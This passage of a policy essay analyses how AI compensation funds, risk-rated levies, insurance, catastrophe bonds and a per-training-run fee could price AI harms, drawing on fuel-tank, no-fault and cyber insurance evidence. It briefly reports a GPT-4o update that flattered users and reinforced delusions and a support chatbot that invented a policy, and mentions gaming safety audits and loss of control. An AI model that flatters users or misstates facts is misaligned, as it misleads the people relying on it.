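Most funds would reset the levy as claims came in. Suppose the levy equals the industry's average harm per unit and the developer has a market share of s. Its own harm per unit has a weight of s in that average, so preventing a dollar of harm saves it only s dollars and saves its competitors the rest. It stops spending on safety when another dollar would prevent just 1/s dollars of harm, which is where s·h′(x) = −1.

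If the levy is instead risk-rated, with a fraction w based on the harm the developer causes and the rest on the industry average, preventing a dollar of harm saves the developer w + (1 − w)s dollars.

This example assumes h(x) = 10e^(−x), a formula chosen for easy arithmetic. A unit then causes $10 of harm if the developer spends nothing on care, and each dollar spent removes about 63 percent of the remaining harm. If preventing a dollar of harm saves the developer k dollars, it spends ln(10k) dollars on care and leaves 1/k dollars of harm. The table assumes four developers, each with a quarter of the market.

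| Rule | Developer's saving from preventing $1 of harm | Care per unit | Harm per unit | Care plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $1.00 | $2.30 | $1.00 | $3.30 |
| Levy fixed in advance | $0 | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Levy reset to the industry average | $0.25 | $0.92 | $4.00 | $4.92 |
| Half of the levy follows own harm | $0.625 | $1.83 | $1.60 | $3.43 |

Tying half of the levy to each developer's own record closes 92 percent of the gap between the reset flat levy and full liability, because the first dollars spent on safety prevent most of the harm. A fund may therefore get most of the benefit without a perfect risk rating.

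Small developers are a bigger problem. Under the reset flat levy, a developer with less than 10 percent of the market would spend nothing on safety, because even its first dollar of safety spending would save it less than a dollar. If half of each developer's levy depended on the harm it caused, a developer with 5 percent of the market would spend $1.66 per unit.

These results assume that the fund replaces lawsuits and pays every loss in full, that developers can afford the levy, and that they know how well each precaution works. They also assume that market shares stay the same and that developers ignore their reputations and regulators. Some of these assumptions make the fund look more effective than it would be. No-fault schemes usually pay only part of a loss, and if this one paid 60 percent, the half-linked levy would lead the developer to spend $1.32 on care instead of $1.83. Administrators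 could correct for that by charging developers more than they pay claimants. Delay also weakens the incentive. If the reset flat levy took three years to reflect new claims, and the developer discounted future savings by 10 percent a year, the combined cost would rise from $4.92 to $5.95.

In the illustrative budget near the start, claims came to $600 million a year. A developer responsible for a quarter of them, or $150 million, might be able to halve that amount with a safety filter. The filter would save the developer nothing under a levy fixed in advance, about $19 million a year under the reset flat levy, $47 million under the half-linked levy and $75 million under full liability. If the filter cost $30 million a year, the developer would have a financial reason to install it only in the last two cases.

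### Compared with today's lawsuits

Many victims now cannot prove negligence or find a solvent defendant, so a developer might expect to pay for only a fraction of the harm it causes. A fund that replaced lawsuits would raise safety spending only if w + (1 − w)s exceeded that fraction.

For a developer with a quarter of the market, the break-even point is 25 percent with the reset flat levy and 62.5 percent with the half-linked one. If courts currently made it pay 10 cents for each dollar of harm, the developer in the example would spend nothing on care, and either levy would increase that. If courts made it pay 40 cents, it would spend $1.39 per unit on care. The flat levy would cut that to $0.92, while the half-linked levy would raise it to $1.83.

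There is no reliable estimate of the fraction for AI, and it probably varies a lot. It may be high for a rich company whose chatbot logs are already in evidence, and close to zero for an anonymous agent that empties bank accounts. If a start-up with $50 million in assets causes $500 million of harm, the fraction cannot exceed 10 percent. A risk-rated levy has an advantage here because it collects a small expected cost every year, which the start-up can pay, rather than a $500 million bill after the harm occurs.

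### What a flat levy does to the amount of use

A levy that doesn't make developers more careful can still reduce harm, because it raises the price of AI and people use less of it. Suppose each unit costs $20 to produce, developers pass on all their costs, and customers buy (100 − P) million units at a price of P dollars.

| Rule | Price | Units bought | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy or liability | $20.00 | 80.0 million | $800 million |
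| Levy fixed at $10 | $30.00 | 70.0 million | $700 million |
| Levy reset to the industry average | $24.92 | 75.1 million | $300 million |
| Half of the levy follows own harm | $23.43 | 76.6 million | $123 million |
| Full liability | $23.30 | 76.7 million | $77 million |

The fixed levy stops customers from buying 10 million units. Each was worth between $20 and $30 to its buyer but cost $30 including the harm it caused, so society is $50 million better off without them. Full liability benefits society much more and reduces use less, because safer products need less money set aside for injuries.

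The effect would be tiny at the illustrative rate for AI, which adds 1 percent to the price. If that increase reduced use by 1 percent and harm fell in proportion, it would prevent $6 million of a $600 million annual loss.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

American petrol stations provide the closest real-world comparison of a flat levy with a risk-rated charge. In the late 1980s, federal regulators began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million for each leak. Private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states created funds to pay for cleanup and damage to other people's property.

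The funds got most of their money from a tax on motor fuel, typically about 1 cent a gallon. Station owners usually paid another $100 or so a year per tank. Neither charge depended on how likely the tank was to leak, though that risk varies enormously. Most serious leaks come from corrosion, and a double-walled tank made of the right materials almost never corrodes.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when Michigan gave up its fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana had set up nearly identical schemes, but claims exhausted the Michigan and Illinois funds by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its station owners had to buy private insurance.

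The insurers based premiums on risk. In 2004 one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums, in present value, but cost $2,600 to $3,000 extra. A previous leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent.

The table gives the average number of stations and other sites reporting a leak each year, per 100 sites.

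| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

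That estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had further to fall. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 instead of 2.56. By this measure, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, or 1,600 using Indiana as the comparison. The effect is still large, but only one state changed its policy, and something else might have happened there at the same time.

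Yin and colleagues considered two other explanations. One was that Michigan had lost more stations, but the share of sites still operating fell by almost the same amount in Michigan and Illinois. The other was that owners had hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. That would have been risky, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a station's soil before a purchase.

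State funds also struggled to enforce their own rules. In theory they could refuse to pay for a leak if the owner had broken federal standards, but refusing would have left polluted soil in the ground. William Foskett, a federal official, said that having money for cleanup mattered more than punishing owners who broke the rules. Administrators of an AI fund would face the same conflict if they could punish a careless developer only by refusing to pay its victims. They would do better to pay the victims and recover the cost from the developer, as the American oil spill fund can.

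Michigan had about 26,000 sites, so a single station's leaks had almost no effect on the tax rate. A flat levy might work somewhat better for AI because far fewer companies would pay it.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain why compulsory insurance can succeed when fines and safety rules do not. Small gas stations escape large fines by going bankrupt, and regulators have too few inspectors to check every underground fuel tank. Regulators can much more easily check that a station has insurance and leave tank safety to the insurer. An AI regulator could take the same approach only if insurers knew which precautions worked.

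### No-fault car insurance and road deaths

Tank owners lost a subsidy and began paying risk-based prices at the same time. No-fault car insurance laws provide evidence about a different change, limits on the right to sue. Under these laws, injured drivers claim from their own insurers regardless of who caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if their injuries or costs exceed a threshold. Sixteen American states had adopted such laws by 1975.

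Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from every state between 1970 and 1998. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the researchers compared them with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. They found that no-fault limits on lawsuits increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. States with stricter limits had more deaths. When they looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though they had far less data.

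Other studies have not found a clear increase in fatal accidents under no-fault insurance. Gallo (1984), in *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, compared the 16 no-fault states with the other 34 and found that their fatal accident rates differed by only 0.7 percent. But Gallo's test could only detect effects larger than about 7 percent, so it can't rule out the 6 percent effect that Cohen and Dehejia later found. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001) found no evidence of an increase in data from 1967 to 1989.

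Cummins, Phillips and Weiss reached the opposite conclusion in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*. They allowed for the possibility that states with particular accident problems were more likely to choose no-fault laws, and still found that these laws were associated with higher death rates between 1982 and 1994. Cohen and Dehejia say their own estimate of 6 percent is towards the lower end of that paper's range. They also cite studies that linked no-fault systems to more deaths in Quebec, Australia and New Zealand.

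On balance, this evidence favours a modest increase in deaths, but it is far from conclusive. The estimates for insurance itself are even less certain. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that deaths rise by 2 percent for every percentage-point fall in the share of drivers without insurance. If the newly insured were average drivers, their death rate would have to triple to produce that result, which is hard to believe. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, finds more deaths where the law requires drivers to buy more cover, so Cohen and Dehejia may be right that insurance increases deaths, even if their estimate is too large.

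Drivers have a strong reason to be careful because a crash can kill them. If limiting lawsuits makes even drivers less careful, it could have a larger effect on an AI company, whose managers are in no physical danger from its product. A company is also more likely than a driver to calculate how much a change in the law would save it.

### Charging employers for their own claims

Workers' compensation pays employees who are injured at work, regardless of fault. Employers pay for it, and many insurers adjust each employer's premium according to its past claims. This practice, called experience rating, corresponds to w in the model.

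WCIRB, which collects workers' compensation data in California, studied employers that became large enough to qualify for experience rating. Three years after their first rating, their claim frequency had fallen by 17 percent relative to unrated employers of similar size in the same industry. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* used older data on 25 American manufacturing industries. When states made benefits more generous, recorded injuries rose less at large firms, whose premiums follow their own claims more closely, than at small ones. The pattern was clear for injuries as a whole but weaker on another measure.

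Claims can fall without injuries falling, because an employer that pays for each claim has a reason to discourage workers from making one. *Experience rating*, a summary from Canada's Institute for Work & Health, cites research in British Columbia that found under-claiming to be common. That doesn't prove experience rating was the cause, but some of the 17 percent fall in California could reflect unreported injuries.

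AI developers might find it even easier to suppress claims. They hold the logs, they can settle quietly with customers, and many victims won't know that an AI system was involved. A fund should therefore base its risk ratings partly on information that developers don't control, such as hospital records or disputed bank payments. It should also penalize concealment heavily, as the fuel tank rules did.

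A company's record also depends on chance. A company that causes one injury a year on average will have a clean record in 37 percent of years. A company twice as dangerous will have a clean record in 14 percent of years, so a single clean year is weak evidence that a company is safe. Insurers deal with this by giving more weight to a large employer's record than to a small one's. An AI fund could similarly vary the weight by type of harm, setting w high for unauthorised purchases, which might produce thousands of claims a year, and much lower for deaths.

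### When do insurers reduce harm?

Michigan's insurers cut leaks even though they also protected station owners from the cost of leaks. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect, meaning that an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates.

The first of two steps in Trout's account is to ask what was distorting companies' decisions before they bought insurance. They might be judgment-proof, expect a government bailout, be racing competitors for customers, or have overconfident founders. If such problems have already made companies careless, an insurer could do a lot to make them more careful. In the model above, this is the case where developers currently pay for only a small fraction of the harm they cause.

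The second step is to ask whether the insurer can and will reduce the risk of harm. It can set premiums according to risk, make the company pay part of each loss, inspect its safety practices, or refuse coverage. Insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. These measures cost money, so an insurer will take them only if they save enough on claims and competitors can't simply copy the results.

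Trout expects insurance to do the least good for small losses and for accidents that injure a company's own customers, because those customers can leave. Haykel describes such a case from April 2025, when a customer service chatbot for Cursor, an AI coding assistant, invented a rule that each subscription covered only one device. Many programmers cancelled, and without a court order the chief executive apologised, paid refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies.

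But customers can only punish mistakes they notice, and a patient may never learn that a model gave a doctor slightly wrong advice. Risk rating probably matters most for people who never bought the product, such as victims of cyberattacks and people whom a lender's AI system wrongly rejects, because they have no subscription to cancel.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical about insurers as regulators. Their 2022 article, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, is among the main critiques that Trout answers. In Trout's summary, critics say that insurers have priced risk too low to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or done little to stop policyholders becoming careless. They also say that some insurers encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Neither side denies that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree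 about how often and under what conditions.

The fuel tank evidence supports Trout, but tanks were an easy case. Insurers knew that old steel corrodes, could check a tank's age from its paperwork, and had thousands of leaks a year to learn from. Insurers of AI models have no precaution as well understood as adding a second wall to a tank. Trout accepts that the market would not solve this alone, and proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic losses only. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover them all. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, presumably because nobody outside the company would then check its safety.

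Like this plan, a compulsory compensation fund would have the advantage that no competitor could undercut its prices. But its administrators would not lose their own money if they charged too little for a dangerous model, and the state tank funds never tried to charge by risk. Lawmakers who want a risk-rated AI levy should require it in the founding law, because administrators may have little reason to introduce one later.

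### Spending the levy on safety research

A fund could also spend some of its income directly on making AI safer. The case for this is strongest for research that would help every developer, because no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

Suppose a tool for detecting dangerous medical advice would cost $100 million to develop and prevent $240 million of harm, with four developers each responsible for a quarter of that harm. Even under full liability, each developer would save only $60 million, so none would build the tool unless it could charge the others for it. A fund could pay for the tool and publish it. Trout argues that AI companies already spend too little on safety research because the upfront costs are large and competitors share the benefits.

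Setting aside $40 million a year for research would raise the illustrative levy from 2 cents to 2.1 cents per million tokens. The difficulty is making sure this money adds to what developers already spend. If they cut $30 million from their own research in response, total spending would rise by only $10 million. The fund should therefore concentrate on work such as comparing competing models, investigating serious incidents and publishing free tools, rather than work a developer would do anyway to sell its product.

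Developers also have to use the research in their products. A developer under a fixed levy would have no financial reason to install a detection tool that slowed its model down, even if the tool were free. The research budget would therefore complement a risk-rated levy but could not replace it. The budget would also need legal protection, since vaccine advisers asked for a similar research charge in 1996 and never got it.

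### Discounts that developers could game

Where claims are too rare to reveal which developers are careful, a fund could offer discounts for passing a safety audit. If developers responsible for half of all use earned a 20 percent discount, the fund would have to raise the standard rate from 2 cents to 2.22 cents to collect the same total, and audited developers would pay 1.78 cents. For a developer that sells a quarter of the illustrative budget's tokens, the discount would save about $44 million a year.

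That is enough to encourage both real improvements and cheating. Suppose a developer could qualify either by spending $35 million on safeguards that prevent injuries or by spending $2 million to train its model on questions similar to the auditor's. The second option is far more profitable. If many developers took it, the fund would be giving away money for good test results while injuries continued at the same rate, and careful developers that had not bought an audit would pay more.

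The tank insurers avoided most of this because they rewarded physical equipment. An owner could not fake a second wall, and engineers knew why it prevented leaks. The nearest equivalents for AI are features that investigators can check in ordinary use. For example, they could check an agent's logs to see whether it asks for approval before it spends money, and the fund could soon tell from its claims whether agents that ask make fewer unauthorised purchases.

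Broader audits of a model's safety need stronger protection against gaming. The fund, not the developer, should choose and pay the auditor. The auditor should use unpublished tests on the version that customers actually receive, and test again after each major update. The fund could also hold back part of each discount for a few years and cancel it if claims against the developer were worse than the audit predicted, much as American nuclear insurers keep part of each premium until they know the industry's losses.

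Haykel's idea of offering legal immunity in return for audits would make a gamed audit much more harmful than a levy discount would. A developer that gamed an audit to get a discount would save some money, but its victims could still claim from the fund and perhaps sue. If it gained immunity the same way, it could escape the lawsuits that might have exposed the bad audit. A fund should have several years of claims data showing that audited models cause fewer injuries before anyone considers trading away the right to sue.

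## How can a rare, enormous loss be priced?

A fund can set its charge for everyday injuries by counting last year's claims, but a disaster that has never happened has no past claims to count. The price of covering one includes the expected loss (the disaster's probability multiplied by the size of the loss), the cost of having the money ready, and a margin for uncertainty about the probability.

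### Saving for a trillion-dollar loss

Suppose the worst disaster a fund must cover would cost $1 trillion. The table uses the illustrative budget's figures of 40 quadrillion tokens a year and a price of $2 per million tokens, and it ignores interest.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss per year | Levy per million tokens | Saved after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | 0.25 cents | $1 billion (0.1% of the loss) |
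| 0.1% | $1 billion | 2.5 cents | $10 billion (1%) |
| 1% | $10 billion | 25 cents | $100 billion (10%) |

If the disaster had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the charge to cover it would be slightly larger than the 2-cent levy for everyday claims. At 1 percent, the charge would add an eighth to the price of AI. Developers could probably pay either charge, but the fund would grow far too slowly, taking 1,000 years to save $1 trillion in the first case and 100 years in the second. In both cases, the disaster would have about a 63 percent chance of happening before the fund was full.

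Interest helps, but only over very long periods. If the reserve earned 3 percent a year above inflation, contributions of $1 billion a year would grow to $1 trillion in about 116 years. An AI disaster could also cut the value of an ordinary share portfolio just as the claims arrived. Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. The fund would therefore do better to hold government bonds.

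### Paying investors to stand ready

A fund that can't save enough in time has to arrange to use investors' money. Suppose it pays them to set aside $100 billion, and they want 5 percent of that a year plus the expected loss. If a third of experts put the yearly chance of losing the whole amount at 0.01 percent, a third at 0.1 percent and a third at 1 percent, the average estimate is 0.37 percent, nearly four times the middle one.

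| Part of the price | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, using the middle estimate | 0.1% × $100 billion | $100 million |
| Margin for disagreement among experts | 0.27% × $100 billion | $270 million |
| Return to investors | 5% × $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | | $5.37 billion |

The total is 5.4 percent of the amount covered, and almost all of it pays for keeping the money available. An ordinary insurer can charge less because the same capital backs many unrelated risks, such as a hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan, which rarely happen in the same year.

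Insurers have indicated similar prices for AI cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expected that a few specialists might sell a leading developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of the limit, and American nuclear site insurance about 0.22 percent.

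Much of that price is probably a charge for how little insurers know about the risk. If it covered only expected losses, insurers would have to expect to pay out the full limit every 10 to 17 years. When several insurers bid for a risk that nobody understands, the one that underestimates it most tends to win the customer and lose money, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves from this.

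At a premium of 6 to 10 percent, covering $1 trillion would cost $60 billion to $100 billion a year, while the illustrative budget implies total AI revenue of only $80 billion. No one could buy that much cover anyway. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than $20 billion of cover, and that the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion, which already backs policies on the country's houses, cars and factories.

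Insurance is also becoming scarcer for smaller AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

Insurers usually estimate future losses by averaging past ones. This works for car repairs because no single repair can change the average much. It fails when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total.

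Suppose 90 percent of AI incidents that cost at least $1 million cost less than $10 million, 90 percent of the rest cost less than $100 million, and so on up to $1 trillion. Each step up is a tenth as common and ten times as expensive, so every step contributes the same amount to the total. Half of the total cost comes from incidents above $1 billion, although only one incident in 1,000 is that large. A fund that had handled 500 incidents would have a 61 percent chance of having had no incident that large, and would probably set its levy at about half of what it needed. Nobody knows whether AI losses follow this pattern, and the fund's early claims would look much the same either way.

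A record without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. It takes 299 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly chance of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and about 3,000 years to rule out 0.1 percent. AI systems also change so quickly that even last year's record may cover products that no longer exist.

Averages are also misleading when losses happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million loss from faulty AI. If the failures are independent, the fund pays about $100 million in a typical year and at least twice that in about one year in 300. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the long-run average is still $100 million a year, but the fund pays $10 billion in about one year in 100 and nothing in the rest.

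In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public statements about their cover to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few foundation models is the one clearly new obstacle to insuring AI. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from an AI provider's mistake.

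Trout and colleagues point out that a change to a model can reach every product built on it. A mild example came in 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the change about a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Trout and colleagues add that a failure might spread less widely than this suggests, because providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build on one provider's model keep another provider's as a backup.

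### Can anyone price one developer's risk?

A fund could set the right total for the whole industry and still charge careful and careless developers the same. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think AI insurers will do this, because cyber insurers did.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss expanding cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find out which security measures worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. Most ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

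Insurers also had poor data. Companies had little reason to report cyberattacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers often can't learn from their own claims, because the lawyers they appoint may not want a written record of which safeguards were in place.

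Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risks to be even harder to price. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, and a company attacked with AI-written software may never find out that AI was involved. They make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. For most other AI risks, they would rely on regulators, starting with mandatory incident reporting.

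Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the total risk fairly well. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, yet they paid out only about 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premiums that year. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits helped, and that pricing the total risk well is little evidence that each customer paid the right price. Insurers can also encourage care without changing the premium, for example by refusing to cover an AI agent that has no protection against hidden malicious instructions.

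Some evidence suggests that insured companies become safer. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured companies, compared with 250 percent across the economy. Companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, so the survey doesn't show that insurers caused the whole difference.

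For catastrophes, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument. Cyber insurers handle thousands of claims and still struggle to tell good customers from bad ones, and an AI fund would have no catastrophic claims. Trout's main defence is that a crude charge based on a company's size would at least discourage excessive use of AI. It would, but like the levy fixed in advance in the previous section, it would give developers no reason to spend anything on safety. To reward care, the fund would need to estimate each developer's risk without relying on past disasters.

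### Catastrophe models

Insurers price hurricane insurance with catastrophe models. A modeller simulates thousands of storms, estimates the damage each would do to every insured house, and ranks the simulated years by their total cost. The insurer can then read off, for example, the loss it should expect to exceed only once in 250 years.

An AI version would begin with an event such as a flaw in a widely used model. The modeller would work out which companies depend on that model, estimate what each would lose, and assign the event a probability. Identifying the companies and estimating their losses is feasible if developers share their customer data, though Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same few providers. Assigning the probability is much harder, because AI has no equivalent of a century of weather records. Trout and colleagues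 also believe that no more than 50 people in the world work full time on failures that arise when many AI agents interact.

The record of other catastrophe estimates is mixed, but Trout finds that insurers did well with dangers they had thought about. Nuclear insurers expected serious reactor accidents to be far more common than the official estimate suggested, and a later study of events found that the insurers had been closer. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, also coped well with COVID-19.

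Insurers did very badly with dangers they had not considered. Many that covered business interruption had not imagined long lockdowns. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

A model of AI risks would have the same weakness, because it could price only the disasters its makers thought to include. It would still be useful for accidents like a failure at a major provider, where most of the uncertainty is about how far the damage would spread. Its estimate for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would be little more than the opinion of the experts who chose the inputs.

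### Catastrophe bonds

With a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money is used to pay claims. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond matures.

The great advantage of these bonds is that the money is already in the trust, so nobody has to chase a bankrupt company for payment. But locking up that money is expensive. If investors wanted 5 percent a year on $1 trillion, the bonds would cost $50 billion a year before counting expected losses. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

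Bond prices alone would not show what investors collectively believe about AI risk, though some people hope they would. If an AI catastrophe bond pays 6 percentage points more than a government bond, the extra interest might reflect a 1 percent chance of disaster and 5 points of reward for bearing the risk, or a 4 percent chance and 2 points of reward. Trout and colleagues add that investors know far less than the developers do, so somebody would still have to inspect the models and estimate the risk before anyone could sell the bonds.

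The contract must also define precisely what triggers a payout. A bond that paid out when total claims exceeded $10 billion might leave investors waiting years while courts decided which losses AI had caused. One that paid out when a major provider went offline for three days would settle faster, but it would pay nothing if the provider's model stayed online and gave dangerous advice.

### Billing afterwards, or relying on the state

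With retrospective premiums, a fund doesn't have to estimate the probability of a loss. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares the formula in Friedman's plan for sharing the cost of a catastrophe to the one the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses to charge American banks for deposit insurance. The FDIC can check its formula against hundreds of bank failures, but an AI pool would have no past catastrophes to check against.

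The members might also be unable to pay. If five developers each promised up to $20 billion, the pool would cover a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, provided all five survived it. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could trigger a stock market crash and make credit scarce just when the developers needed to borrow. Managers can also easily ignore a bill that might never come, particularly at a start-up that expects a larger company to buy it within a few years.

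That leaves the state, which can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades. Spread across 340 million Americans, $1 trillion is about $2,900 each. The government does not have to set the money aside in advance, so it can avoid most of the $5 billion a year that investors wanted in the earlier example.

A free promise from the state to cover such losses would be a subsidy and could make developers and insurers less careful. Trout and colleagues describe the American backstop for terrorism insurance as this kind of subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The nuclear scheme charged operators for the government's promise and has brought in slightly more than it cost. Trout argues that no government can credibly say it would abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. Taxpayers therefore bear this risk even without a promise, so the government might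 as well charge for it.

The fee should reflect the whole cost to society, which can be much larger than the claims. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money. Lost lives and property made up $56 billion of that, and most of the rest came from frightened consumers and lost business. Insurers added to the losses by withdrawing cover, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction projects whose lenders required insurance.

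### A fee for each training run

Trout's 2024 paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* has the most complete plan for charging developers for catastrophic risk. The US government would promise to pay for AI disasters too large for private insurers. In return, developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size.

The fee would depend on effective compute, the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a measure of how efficient the algorithms are. A developer that halved its calculations by doubling its algorithms' efficiency would owe the same fee. Officials would estimate how much various disasters would cost and regularly survey experts, perhaps yearly, on how likely they were. If experts thought that a run of a certain size had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million, and ten such runs a year would raise $1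 billion.

The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own systems but would have a reason to understate the danger. Officials can't reward accurate answers, since nobody can check whether a 1 in 10,000 estimate was right. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the question is whether a training run has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Thirty percent of experts answer yes, but the group's average prediction was 20 percent. The score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

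- yes: ln(30/20) = 0.41
- no: ln(70/80) = −0.13

At $10,000 a point, everyone who answered yes would earn about $4,100, and everyone who answered no would lose about $1,300. The full method also rewards accurate predictions.

Experts have little reason to guess which answer will be surprisingly popular instead of giving their own opinion, because that opinion is itself evidence about what other experts think. Someone who has seen worrying test results will suspect that colleagues have seen them too, and will expect people who haven't seen them to underestimate how many experts are worried.

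To see how this rewards honesty, suppose everyone knows that either 60 percent or 20 percent of experts are privately worried, and that the two cases are equally likely. A worried expert should then predict that 50 percent of the others are worried, and an unworried one that 33 percent are. If everyone else is honest, the expected scores are:

| Expert's real opinion | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
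|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth as long as the others are honest, so Trout would make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. Officials would fine people who colluded, reward whistleblowers and ban participants from polling experts just before the survey.

A payment of a few thousand dollars would not persuade a developer to tell the truth if a lie could cut its fee by $10 million. Trout suggests making the payments much larger or, more simply, ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Its answers would then affect only its competitors' fees. It would have no reason to understate its competitors' risks unless the developers had all agreed to do so for each other, but it might be tempted to exaggerate those risks.

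The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but if they have all overlooked a danger, their answers will still be wrong. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. It has probably never been used to produce a number that a company's largest bill depended on.

Another weakness is that the fee is based on effective compute. If it depended only on the size of a training run, it would not reflect how carefully the developer worked. Trout makes the same objection to the old nuclear indemnity fee. To reflect that care, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and the experts would need to see that developer's safeguards. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would halve the risk from a run with a $100 million fee. Installing it would cut the fee by $50 million and leave the developer $20 million better off, but only if the experts knew about the safeguard and believed it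 worked.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use some of the money to match what developers spend on shared safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money according to a formula called quadratic financing. It takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the result to get the project's total budget.

If one developer gives $4 million, the square root is 2,000, and squaring that gives $4 million, so the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, each square root is 1,000, and the four add up to 4,000. Squaring that gives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula favours projects that help several developers, which each developer would otherwise leave its rivals to fund.

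Matched funding could pay for the $100 million detection tool in the previous section, which no developer would build alone. Four developers could contribute $6.25 million each, and the government would add the other $75 million.

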